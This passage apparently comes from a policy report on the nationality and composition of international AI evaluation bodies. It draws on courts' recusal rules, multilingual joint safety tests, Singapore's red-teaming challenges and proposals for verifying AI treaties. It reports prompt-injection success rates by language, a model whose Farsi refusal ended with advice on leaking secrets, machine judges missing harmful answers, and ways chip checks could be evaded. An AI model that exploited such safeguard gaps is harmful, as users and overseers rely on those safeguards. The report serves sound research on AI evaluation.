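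| African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights | Must not hear the case |
| UN Human Rights Committee | Takes no part in complaints against their state or reviews of its reports |
| World Trade Organization panels | Cannot serve unless the parties agree |
| World Trade Organization Appellate Body | Can hear the appeal |
| European Court of Justice | Can hear the case, and the parties cannot object on grounds of nationality |
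| International Criminal Court | Can hear the case unless the other judges find a reasonable doubt about their impartiality |

The *Statute of the International Court of Justice* gives the court fifteen permanent judges, no two from the same state. If one party to a dispute has a national among them, the other party may choose a judge for the case. If neither does, each may choose one, which would bring the bench to seventeen. The added judges vote on equal terms with the rest. This arrangement is meant to balance national sympathies rather than remove them.

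Adding members to balance a panel works best when there are two sides. If thirty affected countries each added a member to a panel of fifteen, they would outvote the permanent members two to one. The ICJ avoids this by treating states with the same interest as one party, which shares one added judge. An AI body could do the same for countries harmed in one incident, if they could agree on whom to add. The court's rules may also provide for assessors, who sit with the judges but cannot vote. An assessor could supply local knowledge without directly affecting the result.

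The European Court of Human Rights seats the judge elected for the accused state, partly so that someone on the bench knows its law. That judge has one of the seven votes in an ordinary chamber. An AI body might want an Australian for similar reasons, but the relevant knowledge could be about a database rather than a legal code, and an engineer might be the best person to explain it.

The African human rights court takes the opposite approach. Article 22 bars judges from hearing cases in which their own state is a party. In one case, the judges from Mali, Nigeria and Ghana withdrew, leaving eight of the court's eleven judges. The court needs seven to sit, so two more withdrawals would have made a hearing impossible. An AI body with the same rule might have no one left to examine a system that people use all over the world.

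World Trade Organization panels establish the facts of a dispute, while its Appellate Body was set up to consider only questions of law. Markovic suggests that this narrower job, and the Appellate Body members' lack of ties to any government, may explain why they can hear cases involving their own countries. This implies that excluding nationals matters most in fact-finding, which is also the main work of an AI evaluation body. But a trade panel's fact-finding is harder to repeat than a model test, so the comparison again fits AI incident investigators better than testers.

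The European Court of Justice protects its judges by publishing no dissents, so a government can't punish a judge for voting against it. An AI body could keep votes secret for the same reason. But then the public couldn't see whether members tended to favour their own countries, and Markovic thinks this much secrecy would be unacceptable at the ICC.

### The 2012 ruling on a Nigerian judge

One ICC case resembles Australia's position more closely than most trials do, because the judge was from the same country as most of the victims but not the same country as the accused. In 2007 rebels attacked a peacekeeping base at Haskanita, in Sudan's Darfur region. They killed twelve peacekeepers, including nine Nigerians, according to *Defence Seeks Disqualification of Nigerian Judge* (2012). In March 2012 the court assigned Chile Eboe-Osuji, a newly elected Nigerian judge, to the case against two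 rebel commanders, Abdallah Banda and Saleh Jerbo.

The defence lawyers asked the court to remove him because the accused had fought Nigerian troops, most of the victims were Nigerian, Nigeria had supported the judge's candidacy, and he had published a comment on his blog that they considered biased. Nigeria's support was a weak reason, since every ICC judge needs a state's nomination. On 5 June, the date on the ICC's *Notification of the decision on the Defence Request* (2012), a majority of its judges refused the request. They did not accept that sharing the victims' nationality was enough to disqualify him.

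The ruling did not establish that Eboe-Osuji was unbiased, because the ICC presumes that its judges are impartial and whoever objects has to overcome that presumption. In another challenge, reported in International Justice Monitor's *Judges Reject Lubanga's Appeal for Judge Song's Disqualification* (2013), the judges asked whether a fair-minded and informed observer would reasonably apprehend bias. The case also doesn't show how Eboe-Osuji would have voted on the commanders' guilt, because the trial never took place. Jerbo died in 2013 and Banda remained at large.

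The Yugoslavia tribunal had gone further in 2003, when Šešelj objected to a German judge because of the history of conflict between Germans and Serbs. Its appeal judges said that nationality was, and had to be, irrelevant to a judge's ability to hear a case impartially. The tribunal had no judges from the former Yugoslavia, which made this position easier to take.

In 2012 Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb general, asked the tribunal to remove Alphons Orie, a Dutch judge. Dutch peacekeepers had failed to protect the people of Srebrenica, whose massacre was central to the charges. Orie replied that he did not identify with the Netherlands or its government in his work. The tribunal rejected the request within days, in a three-page decision that relied on Orie's statement, according to Markovic. He may well have been impartial, but his assurance was weak evidence of it. An AI body would do better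 to have other people examine such objections and publish their reasons.

Courts have sometimes been surprisingly tolerant of closer ties to governments. In 2019 most ICC judges allowed Judge Kuniko Ozaki to keep working on the trial of a Congolese rebel leader while she was a Japanese ambassador. She later resigned as ambassador, and the judges rejected a defence request to disqualify her (International Justice Monitor, 2019). Japan had no obvious stake in the trial, but an AI evaluator who was also an ambassador would worry many people, particularly if the evaluator's government was negotiating with the developer.

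The court has taken family ties more seriously. Karim Khan, one of the lawyers who objected to Eboe-Osuji in 2012, later became the ICC's prosecutor. His sister-in-law worked as a lawyer for Venezuela's government while his office was investigating events there. In August 2025 the ICC's appeal judges (2025) found reason to believe that there was a ground for disqualifying him and that he had a duty to ask to be excused. A nationality rule would not have excluded Khan, since he is British.

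Markovic thinks the ICC was too lenient about nationality. He would automatically disqualify judges from cases about crimes committed by or against their fellow nationals, and have them consider withdrawing from other cases that strongly affect their country's interests. He relies partly on the studies that found judges favoured their own states, but acknowledges that none of them tested judges in this kind of criminal trial. He also argues that the parties will treat nationality as a sign of bias even if the judge is fair.

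If an AI body adopted Markovic's rule, Australians could not help decide any case about harm to Australia. This might be sensible for the person who leads an investigation, because the developer could otherwise dismiss the report as the victim's own account. It seems excessive for someone running a standard test that others can repeat. Markovic acknowledges that domestic judges may have been crucial to the Special Court for Sierra Leone, which had different goals from the ICC.

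### Trust without access to the evidence

War-crimes courts and AI evaluation bodies both ask the public to believe findings that most people cannot check. Few Cambodians could read through the evidence against the Khmer Rouge leaders, and few Australians could tell from OpenAI's records what its agent had done. Some of the evidence in both cases may also have to stay secret. So people have to judge the findings partly by who made them and how.

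AI may make this problem harder. Rost argues that oversight depends on overseers being able to evaluate a system independently, which becomes more difficult as the system's abilities exceed theirs. He compared six ways of governing AI and found their legitimacy under strain more consistently than the overseers' power to correct or stop a system. The ratings are his own, and he cautions that weak institutions could explain the pattern just as well as powerful AI. But if even the experts cannot fully check a model, the public has to trust their judgement as well as their honesty.

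Hobbs's argument for people who resemble the affected society applies here too. An Australian who had seen OpenAI's logs could tell other Australians whether the logs supported the claim that nobody had opened a patient's record. They would need access to the evidence and permission to speak about it, but not a vote. They might also persuade more of the public than a Kosovar judge could have, since Australians are not divided over OpenAI the way Kosovars are over the KLA.

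## What local evaluators add to AI tests

An Australian who had seen OpenAI's logs might help other Australians believe a finding, but local people can also affect what a test finds. Hobbs thought judges from varied backgrounds would notice different things. AI tests run in 2025 offer some direct evidence on this. The network of national AI institutes put the same prompts to the same models in up to ten languages, and speakers of each language graded the answers.

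### Where local knowledge enters a test

Evaluators choose a harm to look for, write prompts or tasks that might bring it out, run the system and grade what it does.

Where evaluators live affects which harms they consider worth testing. For a test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote ten tasks about fraud, including impersonation and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money).

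Most prompts are first written in English, and a literal translation can spoil them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) points out that keeping English names in a translated prompt mixes languages and makes the safety test less effective. Agent tests are even harder to translate, because translators also have to adapt the agent's software tools. If they change a person's name in the task but not in the tool, the tool may fail for reasons unrelated to safety.

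Running the system depends least on the tester's country, since anyone with the same model and settings should get much the same answers.

Language, law and custom matter most in grading. In one test, a model began its Kiswahili answer with "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), but the AI model acting as judge recorded that the first model had not refused.

### The joint tests

The network has published three joint exercises. In the 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one model, which did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The two exercises of 2025 focused more on safety and compared human graders with machine judges. Vij and colleagues report on the one that tested chatbots. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the one that tested agents, and the table covers its tasks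 on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

| | Chatbot exercise | Agent exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Test material | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language |
| Models tested | Two that anyone can download | One that anyone can download, one closed |
| Machine judges | One | Two |
| Answers or actions that human graders passed, on average | 85% and 74% for the two models | About 46% and 23% |
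| Disagreement between human and machine grades | More than 5% in six languages, up to 18.9% | 15% to 41% |

Singapore's institute led both of these tests and ran them in all the languages on its own platform. The other institutes helped translate the material, and each then graded answers in one to three languages using Singapore's instructions.

In the chatbot exercise, the models were slightly less safe in most other languages than in English. Human and machine ratings differed most often in Japanese (18.9 per cent of cases) and Telugu (15 per cent), followed by Mandarin, Farsi, French and Korean. The usual cause was an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. The machine judge often rated these answers safe because of the warning.

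In results published by Japan's institute, human graders read 800 Japanese answers, 400 from each of two models, and found 111 unacceptable. The machine judge had passed 59 of those 111, and it failed none of the answers that the graders accepted. An evaluation body with no Japanese speakers that relied on this judge would have missed more than half of the harmful answers and reported that the models were safer than they were.

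The Japanese graders could see which model had written each answer and what grade the machine had given, so their judgements weren't fully independent. For the agent exercise, Singapore kept the machines' grades off the main grading sheet. Human and machine graders disagreed more in that exercise, especially in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. But agents' actions are harder to grade than chatbots' answers, the models were different, and Singapore ran each test only once. With 156 tasks, changing three grades moves a result by about two percentage points.

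Native speakers also disagree with each other. The four reviewers for Korea's institute differed significantly over several answers, and some changed their minds when they looked again. One person graded all the Farsi answers, so nobody could tell which of those judgements other Farsi speakers would share.

Machine judges sometimes do better than this. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), a study of ways to make models refuse harmful requests, compared human and machine grades for 300 answers in ten languages. People rated 164 of the answers safe, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated 150 safe. The totals are close, though they could hide disagreements that cancel out. The study also had GPT-4o and an Anthropic model grade a larger set of answers. The two models rated almost the same number of English answers safe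 (305 and 307), but in Swahili one rated 88 of about 315 answers safe and the other rated 111 safe. An evaluation body could probably use a machine judge to see which languages need attention, and then pay people to read the answers in those languages.

### Who controlled the tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) uses the published reports to identify what each institute did. The institutes that led each exercise also ran models and built the grading instruments. Australia ran its own tests in both 2025 exercises, while France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office did so only in the agent exercise. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs in either. Kenya wrote fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them and used its own scoring.

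Adan and colleagues see a pattern in the agent exercise, where the machine judges did worst in languages whose speakers had the least control over the tools. The chatbot exercise doesn't fit that pattern well. Japan helped lead it, yet Japanese had the highest disagreement rate, while Kiswahili was among the four languages at 5 per cent or below. Technical causes, such as the kind of prompt or the choice of judge, may explain more of the errors than the division of work does.

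Adan and colleagues' other argument is stronger. Kenya's graders could report that the machine was misreading Kiswahili, but the reports don't mention any right for Kenya to change the scoring and rerun the test. Canada, a rich country, was in a similar position, so poverty can't be the whole explanation. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that either country may have chosen to specialise in languages.

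### A refusal with a harmful ending

A Farsi answer from the chatbot exercise shows what a foreign grader can miss. The prompt asked for top-secret information about a ministry of defence. In English, the model refused and emphasised the importance of security procedures. In Farsi, it did the same, but then recommended sending such information through messaging apps popular with Farsi speakers, such as Telegram.

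In Farsi, the model refused but then gave advice on how to pass on secrets. The machine judge passed this answer, while the Farsi speaker who read to the end noticed the advice. A foreign grader who read the English answer and assumed that the Farsi one matched it would have passed both, as would someone who looked only for a refusal.

A careful foreign evaluator with a good translation might have caught this too, but translation helps less with norms of politeness. Farsi speakers may find a blunt refusal impolite, and the models' Farsi answers often explained first and declined later, or offered a lawful alternative without ever declining. The machine judge often failed to detect refusals that did not come at the start. An English speaker used to answers that open with "I cannot" could make the same mistake.

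Out of 496 answers, the grader found 21 cases in which the English answer was acceptable but the Farsi one was not. In one case, a user asked what to do about a neighbour who was making unlicensed guns. The English answer said to avoid the neighbour and tell the authorities, but the Farsi answer suggested talking to the neighbour directly.

The correct grade can also depend on local law. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team that graded it in Cantonese pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so there was nothing to infringe. The poem is still in copyright in Britain, where the term is 70 years after the author's death, so the same answer could be a violation there.

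None of this required the affected country to supply the grader. The Farsi speaker worked for Canada's institute, not for Iran's government, and the agent exercise covered Hindi and Telugu without an Indian institute. But emigrants may apply the rules of the place where they now live. The Canadian team translated its Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so its results may not hold in Hong Kong.

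### Singapore's challenge

The joint tests mostly brought in local people after others had chosen which harms to test for. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, involved them earlier in a red-teaming exercise, in which people try to provoke a system into harmful output. The exercise brought together 54 experts in fields such as culture and languages on 5 November 2024, according to IMDA's *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). The experts came from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam.

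More than 300 people from seven countries took part in the challenge online, looking for stereotypes in four models' answers in English and in their regional languages, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*. Before the event, the organisers and testers had agreed on the three kinds of bias that caused most concern in each country. Analysts used software to sort the English answers, but they read the regional-language answers themselves and asked the testers for feedback. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* recommends consulting people in each country on how bad an answer must be to count as harmful.

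The exercise found significant socio-economic biases that were particularly prominent in languages other than English, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council, a trade association. This is evidence that local testers can find problems, but it does not show how often ordinary users encounter them, because the testers were trying to provoke biased answers. The exercise also had no comparison group of foreigners looking for the same stereotypes, so it is unclear how many of the problems outsiders would have found.

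Singapore repeated the challenge in 2026, this time on leaks of private data from AI apps. More than 80 people from 14 Asian countries took part, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the apps' protections were inadequate across languages.

The most useful experiment would give two groups the same list of harms, have one translate English prompts and the other write new prompts in its own language, and compare what each group finds. Neither the joint tests nor Singapore's challenge did this. The Farsi grader suspected that the two methods would give different results, because the translated prompts used formal Farsi and people often write to chatbots informally. African researchers face a similar problem with AfroBench, a set of tests in 64 African languages.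 Many of its tasks were first written in English, so a low score may mean that the model is weak or that the task doesn't suit the language.

### Cyber and biological tests

A tester measuring a model's abilities in hacking or biology needs deep knowledge of those subjects but may need no knowledge of the affected country.

A model's willingness to help can vary by language, because its safeguards can fail in one and hold in another. The chatbot exercise included prompt injections, instructions meant to make a model ignore its rules. They succeeded against one model 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. In Korea's results, 98 attacks worked only in Korean and 29 only in English. A security specialist in London could measure a model's capabilities but would still need Korean speakers to test whether it refuses to use them for someone writing in Korean.

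Even national institutes seem to have few people who can run cyber tests on AI agents. Only three members of the network ran them for the 2025 exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Other members may have lacked computing power or time rather than skill, but an affected country without an institute would probably find the tests even harder to run.

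Security clearance further limits who can do the testing. Testers may have to handle classified information about weapons or unrepaired flaws, and governments usually grant clearance only to their own citizens and those of a few close allies. An international body could hire an expert from Kenya and still be unable to let them do the classified work.

### Access to the models

The developer decides who can test an unreleased model and how closely. The chatbot exercise did not need a developer's permission because it used two models that anyone could download. That access was enough to compare languages, but an evaluator would need much more to find a dangerous ability before a company releases a product.

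The twelve African evaluations from 2022 to 2025 that Adan and colleagues studied had still weaker access. Of the five that compared models' abilities, none documents access to a model before release or to the inner workings of a company's closed model. The findings of these five therefore came too late to affect the decision to release.

Masakhane, a community of researchers on African languages, also tested OpenAI and Anthropic models on questions that its members had translated into six languages. OpenAI gave it free credits, and several of the authors worked for OpenAI. The team could see only the models' inputs and outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic both require researchers to apply again for each project, so a team that publishes an embarrassing result has some reason to worry about its next application. Adan and colleagues don't report that either company has rejected an application for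 this reason.

Governments might also want to test each other's models, for instance to check that a rival is keeping to an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists three difficulties: the testers have to know that they are testing the right model, both sides have to protect their secrets, and the tests have to work. A secure area on a chip could help protect these secrets by running only code that both sides had approved, without showing either side the other's sensitive data. If this worked, a developer would have less reason to care about a tester's nationality. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, and that the science of evaluation is at an early stage.

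Graders need much less access than the people who run the model. Singapore could send graders in Kenya a model's answers without giving them the model, and they could still find the mistakes. Answers from an unreleased model might be confidential, but an evaluation body could ask graders to sign a confidentiality agreement and could show them only the answers in their own language.

### Permanent staff, contractors or partners

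An international body can sometimes get local knowledge without hiring permanent staff. In the chatbot exercise, a grader with the full set of prompts had about 1,400 answers to read. In the agent exercise, a grader had 312 records of the agents' actions to read. Two people could perhaps finish either job in a few weeks. If an international body hired permanent graders for fifty languages, many of them would have little to do between tests.

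Contractors would be cheaper, and the body could hire two or three for each language to check one another's work. But contractors hired for the grading start after others have chosen the harms and written the prompts. If a different person does the grading each year, they also can't easily compare this year's model with last year's.

Partner institutes can take on more of the test. Singapore worked with nine partner institutes for its 2024 challenge. The University of Tokyo (2024) reported that Japan's six participants came from two universities, a research centre, the national AI institute and a deep-learning association. Singapore got expertise in Japanese culture without employing the participants, who returned to jobs where they would keep learning about Japan.

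The weakness of partnerships is their temporary funding. All twelve African projects depended on grants, credits or other support that would run out. None documents a permanent team with its own computing power and several years to follow the systems in use. Kenya's institute has the team and the mandate, but there is no public record of it having the computing power. Developers update their models often, so a partner that can afford only one test will soon have an outdated result.

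Adan and colleagues recommend that every partner lead the work on at least one kind of harm, including scoring, and have direct access to the model. Scoring seems more important than access, because if Kenya decided what counted as a failure in its fraud tasks and had a right to repeat them, it would matter less whose computers ran the model. Without a written right, the institute with the computers could always say it had no time for another run.

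A regional centre could serve several countries that share a language. Kiswahili is an official language in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, so one team in Nairobi could grade answers for all three. It would need advice on Tanzanian and Ugandan law, which a lawyer in each country could give in a few days. French is an official language in many more countries, 27 in all, and France's institute did the grading in the joint tests. A grader in Paris who can judge the quality of an answer's French may not know whether the answer is safe advice in Senegal.

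## Composition rules for an international AI body

Kenya's graders had no documented right to correct the scoring of the joint tests and rerun them. The founders of an international AI body could write such a right into its charter, alongside its rules on board membership and laboratory access. So far, people who have proposed new AI organisations have written much more about powers and votes than about the nationality of those who would hold them.

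### What the published proposals provide

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. A country would pass if it had adopted minimum standards for AI and could enforce them. Other countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries. The board would include states with leading AI industries, states without them, technical experts and civil society groups.

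Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the states that have the most advanced AI industries at the time. The IAEA's outgoing board similarly picks ten countries with advanced nuclear technology to sit on the next board. Trager and colleagues add that other states affected by AI would also need representation, but they don't specify in their outline how many seats those states would get.

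They are more specific about staff, whom the governing body could elect to limited terms, with quotas for broad regional representation. This would spread the jobs widely, but an official who wants another term has a reason to please the governments that vote on it. Electing staff also fits poorly with their own view that an organisation gains credibility from a permanent secretariat independent of its members.

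Belfield describes the tasks of his IAEA-style agency in some detail, from harmonising safety standards to inspecting data centres, but sets no rule on the nationality of its board, staff or inspectors. He thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China, because of hostility between the US and China, Chinese objections to American chip export controls and fears of Chinese espionage. If the agency hired only nationals of member states, this membership would by itself exclude most of the world's population.

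The most detailed text is a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban the largest training runs and have governments monitor smaller ones. An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would decide by consensus. A technical body under the Council would track chips, set limits and test models.

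The treaty's articles that create the technical body and govern its tests don't mention its officials' nationality. Under other provisions, American and Chinese inspectors would each have to approve monitored training runs, and both countries would supply auditors to work inside high-risk organisations. Each country would also run its own verification, and the technical body would have to give both everything it learned. An Australian could presumably work for the technical body, but Australia would have no equivalent right to its information.

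Other countries would have smaller roles. Each member state would send a representative to the division that decides which AI research to restrict. The Executive Council could also invite selected countries to its debates and show them sensitive information, without giving them a vote. Scher and colleagues defend the inequality by arguing that no agreement would work without the United States and China, that neither trusts the other, and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

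### Five rules and what they cost

The simplest rule is to reserve seats for affected countries. This guarantees them a say even if their candidates would lose an open competition, but the founders have to name the countries before anyone knows where the harm will occur. They could instead leave a seat or two empty and fill them case by case. Either way, the charter should specify whether the holder must be a national of the affected country and set a deadline after which the panel can proceed with the seat vacant. Without a deadline, a government could delay an awkward finding by appointing nobody.

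Countries in a regional group could share a seat and take turns holding it. This keeps the body small, but each country may wait a long time for its turn. If the 55 members of the African Union shared one seat with three-year terms, a full rotation would take 165 years. The country holding the seat may also have little interest in its neighbours' problems, or be on bad terms with them.

A permanent regional office would depend less on rotation between countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes regional authorities under organisations such as the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. They would handle disputes, adapt standards to local law, and check signed records from AI chips to see whether developers had followed the rules. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, wants to avoid a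 system in which only people from rich countries do the checking. Several countries could pool their few specialists in such an office, though it would need money and computing power that many regional organisations lack.

A recusal rule would bar nationals of a developer's country from decisions about that developer's models. The body would lose some of the people who understand those models best, and it would have to decide which country counts as the developer's. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American parent company, so a strict rule might exclude both British and American members. Members should also recuse themselves when their employers or investments create a conflict of interest, since a rule based on nationality wouldn't identify those conflicts.

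Liaison posts are a cheaper way to include affected countries. A liaison officer would know whom to call in a particular government and could explain to colleagues how its health system or electricity grid works. In the Medicare breach, this might have saved several days. But an officer without a vote may be easy to ignore, and one who learns of an attack on their own country will be under great pressure to pass the news on. The charter should specify what officers may tell their governments and how soon. If a public server has an unrepaired flaw, they should probably be allowed to immediately share everything needed to fix it.

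Finally, a body can select people openly on merit and cap the number from each country, as the UN's AI panel does with its limit of two per nationality. But if applicants come mainly from ten rich countries, a cap may do little more than divide the posts evenly among those ten.

### A vote in a panel of nine

The effect of these rules depends on how the body votes. Suppose a panel of nine must approve a model before its developer can release it. Four members come from countries that the model would affect, four from countries with no particular stake in it, and one from the developer's country.

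When n members vote and approval needs q votes, any n − q + 1 members can block approval, because the remaining members are too few to approve the model. On a body with nine voting members, four of them from affected countries, a five-vote threshold means that blocking takes 9 − 5 + 1 = 5 members, so those four cannot do it alone. If approval needs six votes, four members are enough to block, so the affected countries together have a veto. Consensus would give every member a veto.

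Suppose the member from the developer's country withdraws and approval still needs five votes. With eight members left, blocking takes 8 − 5 + 1 = 4 votes, so the affected countries have a veto again. The withdrawal has the same effect on the count as a vote against the model. Founders who only wanted to remove a possible bias towards the developer would also let any four of the remaining members stop the release.

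Lowering the requirement to four votes out of eight would let the affected countries approve the model even if everyone else opposed it. It would be better to bring in a substitute from an uninvolved country. The panel would then have nine voting members again, and five votes would be enough to approve the model over the objections of the four affected countries.

All of this assumes that the model stays off the market until the panel approves it. If the model is already in use and stays in use unless the panel votes to stop it, any four members can keep it running, because stopping it takes six votes. The affected countries can still use their veto to prevent a stop, but they are more likely to want the model stopped, and for that they need two votes from the other five members. The four members from uninvolved countries can keep the model in use even if all five of their colleagues want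 to stop it.

| Members voting | Votes needed | Members needed to block | Can the affected four block a release alone? | Extra votes the affected four need to stop a model in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 5 | No | 1 |
| 9 | 6 | 4 | Yes | 2 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 | Yes | 1 |

Raising the requirement from five votes to six therefore helps the affected countries before release but hurts them afterwards. Cambodia's supermajority rule similarly protected investigations before trial and defendants at trial.

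Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, a training run that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ computing operations could not begin without written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors, so either country could prevent it. Once the run was under way, the technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities, but any member of the Executive Council could veto that decision and let the run continue. Together, these articles seem to let the United States stop a Chinese run before it starts and protect an American run from a pause.

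If founders want affected countries to have equal power before and after a model's release, they need to require more votes to approve a model than to stop one. In a panel of nine, requiring six votes to approve and four to stop would let four members from affected countries prevent a release or end it. Many governments would object to a minority withdrawing a system that their own hospitals or banks relied on. A time limit would partly meet this objection. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, the head of the technical body can change certain limits immediately in an emergency, but the changes lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves them. Similarly, four votes could suspend a model for thirty days, and five could extend the suspension.

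The counts show what a group could do if its members voted together, but members from affected countries may well disagree with one another. For example, a model that helps criminals commit fraud in Kenya might also help doctors in Peru. The rule also has to cover absences. If approval needs a fixed number of votes, an absence has the same effect as a no vote, so a member could help block a release without explaining why.

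### Governing seats

States should hold the seats on the governing board because they fund the body and agree to its mandate, and the board decides both budgets and mandates. Some seats could go to the states with the largest AI industries, and regional groups could elect the rest. Every state would keep its vote on general matters but lose it when the board decided whether to inspect or restrict one of that state's own companies, much as the states involved in a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention lose their vote on it.

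The United States and China might refuse to join on these terms, and without them the body would have few leading developers to oversee. Scher and colleagues give both countries a veto for essentially this reason. Trager and colleagues also accept that powerful states may stay away unless they have extra influence, even if that is less fair to other states. They mention permanent seats, consensus decisions, and votes weighted by factors such as the size of a country's economy.

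This is a serious objection, but permanent seats already answer much of it. A veto over one's own case is a much bigger concession. In Scher and colleagues' treaty, a challenge inspection needs consensus in the Executive Council, and the article on inspections does not exclude the country under suspicion from the decision. China could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. As a safeguard, the treaty relies on countries continuing to watch each other with their own intelligence services, which is of little help to a country without comparable services.

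Affected countries could also use their markets to bargain. Under Trager and colleagues' plan, a developer whose government stayed outside the organisation could lose customers in every country that required a certificate. The European Union or India could credibly threaten this alone, but Senegal would have to act with other countries. If the two largest AI powers still refused to join, the organisation could test models already on the market, but it couldn't force anyone to open a laboratory to inspectors.

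Founders can also divide board seats by interest instead of by country. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, gives equal voting power to environmental, social and economic chambers. An AI body could give a third of its votes to organisations of patients, workers or consumers. These groups may have more in common with their counterparts abroad than with their own governments. The body would then have to decide which organisations represent each group, which could be as contentious as choosing countries.

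### Expert panels

A sensible starting point for an expert panel is open selection, with a cap on the number of members of any one nationality or from any one employer. When a decision concerned a developer based in a member's own country or connected to their employer, the member would answer colleagues' questions in writing and then withdraw. The panel would keep a list of substitutes so that withdrawals didn't change the number of votes.

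A developer could fairly complain that this arrangement is one-sided. It removes the American from a decision about an American model, but keeps four people from countries that fear the model will harm them.

The complaint is fairly weak before a release, because the members' countries have not yet been harmed and may benefit from the model as well as suffer from it. With a substitute and a five-vote rule, members from affected countries also have no veto. The complaint is much stronger after an incident. An Australian who voted on whether OpenAI had concealed part of the Medicare breach would be judging a dispute to which Australia was a party. The charter could have that member give up the vote but stay as an assessor, so that an Australian could still vouch for the evidence at home.

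When people use a system worldwide, recusal should apply only to countries with a specific injury or a company in the case. A broader rule would soon leave the panel with no members.

### Permanent staff

The body should choose its permanent staff by examination and practical tests, with a cap on each nationality across the whole organisation. It should directly employ everyone who handles developers' secrets, rather than borrow staff from governments. A few posts could be for regional liaison, and their job descriptions would include the ability to deal with particular governments.

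A nationality cap may force the body to reject people it can't replace. If it had 100 technical posts and a cap of 15 per nationality, and 40 of the 100 best applicants were American, it would have to reject 25 of them. Few people can run cyber tests on AI agents, so some of the rejected applicants might be the only ones who could do that work.

How much the cap would weaken the staff depends on how good the next 25 applicants are, which their examination scores would show. If they score nearly as well as the applicants the cap excludes, the body loses little. If nobody else can do a particular job, the director could waive the cap for that post, publish the reason and limit the contract to two or three years while the person trains a successor. Without a time limit, waivers could easily become permanent, and some posts would in practice belong to one country.

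Developers will also worry about what staff take with them when they leave. Trager and colleagues warn that people in such an organisation could learn valuable algorithms and training methods, even by accident. They recommend the approach the IAEA took when governments began to share intelligence with it in the 1990s. The agency made staff sign confidentiality agreements, showed the material to only a few of them and punished breaches. Some governments briefed only the director general and a handful of trusted officials. These safeguards work the same way whatever a person's nationality, so they offer a way to protect secrets without excluding whole countries.

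### Test teams

Nationality should matter least when choosing teams for standard tests that others can repeat, and most when choosing teams for visits after a complaint. Graders would need the right language and legal knowledge but could be of any nationality. A team visiting after a complaint would exclude nationals of the complaining country and the developer's country, as in a chemical weapons challenge inspection, but each country could send an observer.

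Scher and colleagues would require both the state requesting a challenge inspection and the state being inspected to approve the inspectors. Either state could then reject anyone it found inconvenient, as Iran has done with IAEA inspectors. In their treaty, the technical body keeps lists of approved inspectors, which would help if states had to object before a dispute began.

A developer's government may object to any foreign tester, whatever their nationality, because an unreleased model could be worth billions of dollars and have military uses, and the tester might copy it. Trager and colleagues think dangerous knowledge would probably spread if an international body examined the most advanced companies. They would have each company's national regulator examine it, and have the international body check only whether the regulators met its standards. This protects secrets well, but it would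 have left Australia dependent on an American regulator to discover what an American company's agent had done to the Medicare portal.

A technical solution might let testers check the important facts while learning less. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, describes six ways to check how a developer uses large numbers of AI chips. One is to attach devices that intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with what the developer declared. Both sides would examine the devices beforehand, and the analysis would keep models, data and code confidential. A test team might then only have to confirm that nobody had tampered with the equipment. Belfield suggests something similar, with inspectors examining a random selection of chips or racks.

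According to Baker and colleagues, developers have yet to build or properly test much of the technology these methods need, and without substantial further research, states could probably evade the checks on chips. Interviews with employees and protection for whistleblowers need less preparation, but they work only if someone who knows about a violation is willing to talk or unable to hide it. A country with no hardware engineers would also have to trust someone else's examination of the devices. A record of what ran on a set of chips wouldn't necessarily reveal that an AI agent had broken into a server elsewhere.

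In the meantime, test teams could use the precautions in Scher and colleagues' treaty. Staff would examine training data under supervision, with a log of what they opened, and inspectors couldn't remove storage devices or data from the site. This wouldn't stop someone from remembering a clever training method, so the most sensitive visits would still require people whom both governments trusted, often nationals of a few friendly countries. The affected country might have to settle for an observer, a full copy of the findings about its own systems and the right to request a retest.
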